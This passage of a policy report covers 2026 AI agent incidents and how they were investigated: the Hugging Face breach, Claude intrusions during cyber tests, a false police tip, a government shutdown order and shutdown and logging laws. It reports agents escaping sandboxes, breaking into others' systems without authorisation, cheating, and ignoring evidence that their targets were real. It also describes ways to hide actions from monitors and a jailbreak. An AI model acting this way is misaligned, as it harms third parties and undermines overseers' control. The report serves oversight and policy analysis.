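OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It removed some figures and details of how the research model was trained, citing intellectual property, and allowed no more than thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private version had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

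Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the free access. OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They said this had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would not need to stay on good terms with the company, but no such investigator produced a comparable account within six weeks of the breach.

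METR had already argued for deeper access. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to investigate how an incident arose in training and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this work could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was one of these narrower inquiries.

### Anthropic rereads its transcripts

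OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026). Each run already had a log, but Anthropic did not discover the intrusions recorded there until this review.

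The three incidents comprised six of the 141,006 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. A person who spent ten minutes on each run would need nearly twelve working years to read them all, so Anthropic had AI agents do the searching. The search missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, when a request for records from METR, an outside organization, forced the company to make a better inventory of what it held. In the missed transcripts, they found a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

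Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but the scan would have missed an intrusion that left no recognisable sign of internet access, and the review relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

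Anthropic also changed its mind about what the records meant. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures. The evaluation partner's setup had mistakenly allowed internet access, the instructions told Claude there was none, and Claude's recorded reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a way that favoured continuing and had acted recklessly. It regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

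The new conclusion came partly from replaying the transcripts. Staff restarted a model from a chosen point, changed the evidence it saw and observed whether it acted differently. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, continued even when the edited evidence made it more obvious that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A replay requires the full text of everything the model had seen, so an event log of only tool calls and times would not have been enough for this experiment.

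Replay also showed that an apparent success was misleading. In one incident, an unreleased research model realised that its target was real and ended its attack, which looks in the log like a safeguard that worked, if late. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. The single recorded stop therefore showed that the model could stop, but not that it usually would.

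The January incident involved a different failure. According to Anthropic's summary, the early Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it tried to abort its task and had no way to do so in its environment. A count of completed refusals would omit this case, even though it reveals a fault that engineers could easily fix by giving every agent a working command to end its own task.

METR is now investigating all four incidents under broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

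### How long the records waited

Anthropic made another disclosure on 9 October. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have information about a case. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

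AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates of discovery and notification. Those dates appear below with the dates for three other incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
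| Australian health data portal (Medicare) | June 2026 | By September | OpenAI apologised in September |
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | After the August check of missed transcripts | September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Police told on 7 October; public on 9 October |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the overall delay unacceptable. The first delay occurred because people rarely read the records of routine tests. Better monitoring would not have shortened the second, because Anthropic already knew about the tip. OpenAI took about nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face breach and told Hugging Face the same day, but it had an advantage because Hugging Face was already investigating.

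The police also had a record. After Anthropic contacted them, they found the tip among the site's submissions, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. The spam filter had caught the message without anyone learning that an AI model had written it. Filtering out false reports protects detectives, but it also makes people less likely to ask where the reports came from.

Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its October report is a form of persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. In another case, the model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's site. Anthropic judged the real-world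 effects of the October incidents to be minimal. That seems right for the police tip, which nobody read, but the model would have sent the same text even if the police's spam filter had been too weak to catch it.

### Monitoring and automatic shutdown

OpenAI's main promise after the breach was to have software read the agents' records while the agents are working. The software examines a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts) and tool calls, and alerts staff to signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around security. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

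The report puts all of these measures under the heading "Changes made", but its own wording shows that some were unfinished on 26 August.

| Measure | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of frontier models' reasoning during training and tests, and of internal coding agents | Introduced; coverage of every workload with tools was still a goal |
| Notice to staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem | A goal |
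| Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts, with power to end the experiment | In use |
| Automatic termination if nobody answers the page | In development |
| A tool to halt tests across the company by model, agent or task | In development |

On 19 July, the 30-minute rule would have ended the runs by about 13:03, allowing half an hour for the notice and another half hour for the decision. That was before the agents stole the access tokens at 14:43 and took over the host machine at 15:59. The rule also calls for a pause when there is doubt about a run, whereas on 27 June the staff had let a suspicious run continue. Automatic termination would go further and resembles the manoeuvre that UN Regulation 157 requires when a driver ignores a request to take over. Both rules will stop some runs unnecessarily. To find out how many, OpenAI would have to record every alert, including the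 ones its staff dismissed.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many of the agents described their cheating openly. But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied, which is easier than catching a new one. Anthropic's new monitors of recorded reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because they accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation, but its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

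Little public evidence shows what OpenAI has since delivered. In September it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Anderson. The disclosure suggests that someone was reading the records, but neither it nor the training pauses described in the next section establish which of the promised tools were working. Wijk and colleagues could not check the plan because their terms excluded it.

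Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it resumed internal cyber tests with new measures in place, built a similar classifier for higher-risk training, and extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Some training environments were still waiting for manual review. After the October incidents, according to AFP, Anthropic turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

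### Who should be able to read the logs

Almost everything the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies or from people they chose to give access. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen have asked for more of the underlying records. The Trump administration has focused on notification. After Anthropic's October report, Federal Trade Commission spokesman Joe Gabriel Simonson said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and called the process "not optional". A company that notifies a victim still decides how to describe what happened.

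The best argument for releasing raw logs is that the first description is often incomplete or mistaken. Anthropic's second reading of the logs did not support its July account of Claude's beliefs. OpenAI and the outside investigators drew different conclusions about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and the first batches of transcripts OpenAI supplied covered less than a third of the relevant activity. All of this could have happened without bad faith. If more people had been able to read the originals, they would have had more chances to find the errors and could have published them without the company's approval.

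Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 intrusion, the incident that worried it most, so that others could build on its analysis. Outsiders can check the company's claim that the model ignored strong evidence that its target was real. But Anthropic chose which transcript to publish, and outsiders cannot tell from one run whether the company missed other incidents.

The objections to a general release are also serious. The logs from July contain other people's passwords and access tokens, private data from Hugging Face and working methods for breaking into systems. Much of the risk of publication would fall on Hugging Face and its users, whose data the agents had already taken without permission. Removing the dangerous parts from millions of lines would be slow, and a mistake could expose a system that nobody had yet repaired. Companies also regard a model's raw reasoning as a trade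 secret because competitors could learn from it how the model was trained. This concern is legitimate, but it is also the easiest objection for a company to use when it wants to withhold logs that are merely embarrassing.

The message board held 1.2 million relevant entries, and three experts with a large computing budget needed AI to understand them. A journalist or congressional aide who received the files would probably have to rely on the same kind of model, but could still test particular claims, for example by checking whether a quoted passage is in its original context.

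Most of these objections concern publication and are much weaker against giving an independent investigator confidential access. The investigator could read the passwords and trade secrets without publishing them, as the court's restrictions on access to the 20 million ChatGPT conversations were meant to ensure. The investigator would also need to be able to choose the period, the questions and the sample, and the OpenAI arrangement was weakest on this point. At the start of an inquiry, a company could also give an outside body a hash of the complete dataset, so that a later investigator could confirm that the records had not changed, even if the public never saw them.

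### Evidence from outside the companies

An agent that reaches the internet can leave traces on other people's computers, so some evidence does not depend on the developer. Hugging Face's reconstruction is the best example. According to The Insider, Transluce, an independent research lab, has also recorded a failed, rudimentary attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably connected to OpenAI. OpenAI has disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on the sites of other US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

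The word "presumably" matters because a website's log can record the time, network address and content of a request, but usually not which model produced it or what instructions the model had. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events and still could not name its attacker until OpenAI called. Outside records can show that something happened and that a developer left something out, but they reveal little about why an agent acted or whether anyone tried to stop it.

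They also come from an unrepresentative sample. An outsider can find an agent only if it contacted a system whose owner keeps logs and has a reason to read them. Clumsy attacks are easier to recognise than careful ones, and outsiders can't see behaviour that never leaves a company's network. For example, nobody outside OpenAI had a chance to notice the message board in Artifactory during the weeks it operated.

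Collections of incidents have the same biases. The Agent Incident Registry's 487 records are useful for finding examples and comparing kinds of failure, but a registry can include only events that somebody noticed and reported. Anthropic's reviews of its cybersecurity tests found four intrusions that a registry could list, while a company that never searched would add none and might look safer. The total also depends on what the compilers treat as one event, since they could count the Hugging Face breach as a single incident or as the separate acts of about 700 agents. Nor does the total show how often agents misbehave, because estimating that would require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which only the developers have.

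## Stopping a whole model: company pauses, a government order and the AI Kill Switch Act

Developers also supply most of the public record when someone stops a whole model or training run. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work several times. The US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, and in July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order a shutdown.

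| Stop | Trigger | Scope | Who decided | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model (reported 20 July) | New kinds of failure during internal use | Staff access to one model | OpenAI | New tests, closer monitoring |
| OpenAI, two weeks (reported 18 August) | The Hugging Face breach; early test results for a new model, Astra | One kind of training for models meant for release | OpenAI | Safer research environments, wider monitoring |
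| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Accounts differ | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI | Attack tests, repairs, no internet access |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Probably the intrusions in its own test records | External cybersecurity tests; higher-risk training | Anthropic | New safeguards; manual review of some training environments |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | In the order, foreign nationals; in practice, everyone | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | None published in advance |
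| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A "covered incident" | From a slower service to a full shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | None in the bill |

### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited staff access to a model trained for long tasks after staff saw failures that pre-release tests had missed. By 20 July, OpenAI had let some staff back in, after building new tests from those failures and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The new tests gave OpenAI a restart condition that someone could check later by running them again.

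OpenAI imposed broader restrictions in response to the Hugging Face breach, first stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August without giving the start and end dates of the two-week halt.

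The two-week pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. Smaller training runs, tests and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. The company restarted it on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

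OpenAI's second reason for slowing down was that early tests suggested Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. It slowed Astra's development on 7 August, as the framework required, and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A written threshold makes a decision easier to examine afterwards, but OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results. It also commits more generally to slow or stop work when continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk" (OpenAI), which leaves even more to its judgement.

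Some of the August restart conditions were specific enough for an auditor to check. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The requirement for "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" is harder to check because the announcement did not say how much evidence would be enough.

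Despite these conditions, there was another escape in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI reported that the escape happened on 20 September and triggered the pause. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The dates favour OpenAI's explanation, since it later said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which means it began on 20 September. The earlier incidents may still have influenced how much work OpenAI stopped. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which does not fit this timeline and may be missing a digit.

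OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), though this wording does not rule out a route that takes more effort.

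The results also cast doubt on the August restart. OpenAI had attacked its own environments during that pause too, yet a configuration error let a model out within weeks. METR and Redwood Research separately reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

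Anthropic's summer pauses are less well documented. In its August post on alignment and security, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. When it cut off Claude's internet access in testing in October, it set a clearer condition for restoring access, which was reliable monitoring, but Anthropic itself would decide whether the monitoring was reliable enough.

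### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June shutdown began with a government order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

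The department had restricted one group of users, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A log entry that recorded only "government order" would leave out this reason and would not show that a company able to verify nationality could have kept serving Americans.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood from verbal evidence that someone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

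Anthropic argued that this was no reason to withdraw a model. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It also said the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters block as a safety margin. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown was spurious in this report's sense. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its comparison also covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, so it could not rule out that a similar method would unlock something worse.

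Little of the government's reasoning is public. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements can both be true, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but outsiders can't weigh them without seeing the evaluation.

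Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks. The model came out on 9 June, so even its earliest conversations should have remained available until 9 July, after the shutdown had ended. Anthropic could have searched them for signs that anyone else had used the technique, but neither of its two posts reports such a search. Either result would have been more direct evidence about the danger than a comparison with other models.

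### A letter the government did not publish

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June. Such notices, known as "is informed" letters, are normally confidential. The department has used them fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

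The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported skill at cyberattacks gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

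A more basic question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside its rules. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

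The government's best reply is that access could transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers on a large scale and trains a rival model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument is enough, because the bureau has said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The same regulations also exclude compiled software from this kind of control when a company shares it with foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The objection is persuasive, but it leaves open whether large-scale distillation is close enough to actual transfer. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada put the legal theory before a federal court on 23 June, and the department dropped the controls a week later.

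Kessler also told the committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none for this kind of letter. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well. Their involvement might have produced a fuller record of the reasons for the letter and of any disagreement.

### How service came back

On 18 June, four members of the House asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for that record. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what criteria the department would use to restore access, and who would decide. The members wanted answers by 26 June.

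On that day Lutnick instead partly lifted the controls. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and allowed organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Fable 5 remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense under a law concerned with who receives a product. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* objected that the letter did little to answer the deeper questions about the order.

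The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

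It is unclear which of these changes the government required. The classifier addressed the reported jailbreak, while most of the promises concerned future models. If the government required only the classifier, another company could meet a similar demand by fixing a specific fault, but if it required the promises, the company would have to negotiate. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in a June executive order. Under that process, developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

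An informal government request leaves even less to examine than an order, because a court has nothing to review if the company agrees. Mayer Brown describes another developer that limited a launch to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was one of the four members who wrote to Lutnick. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917. Their announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

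The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a print dated 13 July, covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. To be covered, a company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year. Covered companies would need to be able to stop a system from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely.

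A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
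- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires harm. Read literally, the fourth could include a coding agent that tidies up files without being asked, although the bill's own examples are more serious, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The 15 days run from discovery, so the deadline would not have shortened the 72 days that Anthropic took to notice its false police tip. By comparison, nuclear plants must report a reactor scram within four hours.

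If Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, the bill sets out what would follow:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders a response in proportion to the incident.
2. The company preserves the model's weights and telemetry, the data that a system sends back about its own operation.
3. It tells operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as is practicable.
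4. It confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
5. The department verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
6. The Secretary reports to Congress on the finding behind the order, each action ordered and the company involved.

The preservation step would help investigators most, since a replay like Anthropic's requires both the transcript and a working model. The bill covers the weights, but it does not define "telemetry", and a company could argue that the word means performance data, not conversations. The duty also begins only with the order, and the company may have deleted the transcripts by then.

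The government audit could catch an incomplete shutdown like OpenAI's in July, if an inspector checked the company's servers against its confirmation. But the audit covers only whether the company obeyed the order. The bill has no similar step for finding out why the incident happened, although the department could use its general power to demand documents and testimony.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives customers no similar right to challenge an order, although a customer took the June directive to court.

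The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no standard that a company must meet before switching its system back on, so an order could last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court intervened. Lieu had asked Lutnick for such criteria five weeks earlier. Under Lieu's bill, a company in Anthropic's position would know the legal basis of the order but still wouldn't know what it had to fix.

The maximum civil penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that just met the $500 million revenue threshold would owe $500 million after 25 days. Small violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them.

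### The bill and the incidents behind it

The bill might not have applied to either the Hugging Face breach or the Anthropic shutdown, though its sponsors say it "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. The government could argue that the breach still counts, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and control ended when the agents reached the internet. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its agents were still working on the test's tasks when they attacked.

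Most of the agents also ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers systems that a company sells to others, so it might not have covered that model even without the testing exclusion. The same is probably true of the model that escaped in September. Excluding tests makes sense because engineers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and having to report it every time they succeed would discourage them. Congress could keep that protection and still cover incidents in which a system under test affects someone else's computers.

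The Anthropic case fits poorly for a different reason. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but no public evidence shows that the model resisted a shutdown, hid its actions or caused damage on the scale that the bill requires. The government would have had to argue that the model was pursuing an unintended goal when it answered a prohibited request. The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, though supporters describe a broader power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the bill would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions that kind of risk only among the matters the department must consider when it writes rules for companies.

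The bill would also keep much of the evidence from the public. Nonpublic information that a company submits would be exempt from disclosure under federal, state, local and tribal records laws. Companies may report more candidly if competitors and attackers cannot read their reports, but the exemption covers more than sensitive passages and has no end date. The bill also does not require the Secretary to make the report to Congress public. The notice to users would at least reveal that an order existed. In June, the public learned of the government's order through Anthropic.

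### Supporters, doubts and prospects

Supporters argue that no law currently guarantees that a company can switch off its most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, adds that developers able to shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. If so, companies already have a reason to build the switch, which weakens the case for requiring it. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though this doesn't necessarily show support for the bill's rules on who may use the switch or what the public may read afterwards.

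DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the law would depend on cooperation from companies that want to make a profit, and that future models might be able to bypass a kill switch. Audits and daily penalties partly address the first concern. The bill's requirement that companies report sabotage of a shutdown would help with the second only if the company notices the sabotage. A switch also stops only the copies that a company controls, so the original developer cannot turn off a copy run by someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights.

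A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, fits the Hugging Face case more closely. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could use this power on a training run or an unreleased model, without waiting for an incident. Because the decision would depend heavily on a prediction, the record of why officials considered a catastrophe imminent would matter even more than it did in June.

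As of 26 November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. If that fails, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its chances in the House may then improve, since Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and Lieu will be their caucus chair. President Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

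## Laws that require logs and incident reports

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to produce logs. These systems include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and other sensitive fields, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just by answering or refusing questions, so the logging articles would probably not have applied to Grok's images or Copilot's "blocked content". They also have little direct effect on cars, which the Act leaves mainly to separate vehicle rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

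### Logs, retention and the stop button

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must technically allow for the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. Its logs must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

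- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification (an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose);
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

Article 12 describes what the log must make possible, but for most systems it does not specify which fields to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a crowd for faces on a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not include the reason a use ended, so a shutdown would appear only as an end time. They also need not include the face of a wanted person whom the system failed to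 match.

Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. The six-month minimum can end before an affected person learns of a possible fault. If a hiring system wrongly rejects someone on 5 January, for example, the minimum period ends in July, which is too early if she learns of the fault in August. The phrase "under their control" also leaves a gap if a subcontractor holds the only copy.

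Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article does not require the system to log who pressed the button or why.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. According to Mondaq, a system already in service on the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer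 could therefore install scoring software in November 2027 and, without a significant design change, use it for years without the required logs.

### Whether a refusal or shutdown needs its own entry

Article 12 does not mention refusals, filter blocks or shutdowns. A provider must log such an event only if it is relevant to one of the three purposes, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, lists the handovers and stops that a car must record and the reasons that can be recorded for them.

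The purposes still limit what a provider can leave out of its log. If a safeguard halts a system because its outputs look discriminatory, the halt is direct evidence that the system may present a risk to fundamental rights, and the provider would struggle to justify a log that could not record it. Leaving out a routine refusal, such as a system declining to read a file in an unsupported format, would be easier to justify. But if the unsupported files came mostly from one group of people, the same refusal could be evidence of discrimination.

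Article 26 creates a record of some shutdowns outside the log. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk of the kind described in Article 12, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority without undue delay. The notice would show that a person stopped the system and what the deployer suspected. An employer that switched the software off because it was slow would have no such duty.

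### A hiring system that stops scoring

Suppose a retailer uses AI software to score 2,000 job applications, but the scores stop appearing, leaving 300 applications without one. Recruiters invite the 50 applicants with the highest scores to interview, so nobody considers those 300. A bias monitor may have halted the scoring, a recruiter may have pressed the stop button, the model may have refused to score certain applications, or the server may have crashed.

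| Record | What the Act clearly requires | What it leaves to the provider's risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic event log | The system must be able to produce one | Format and level of detail |
| Halt by the bias monitor | The log must be able to capture events relevant to identifying risks | Whether the entry includes the score, threshold and rule version |
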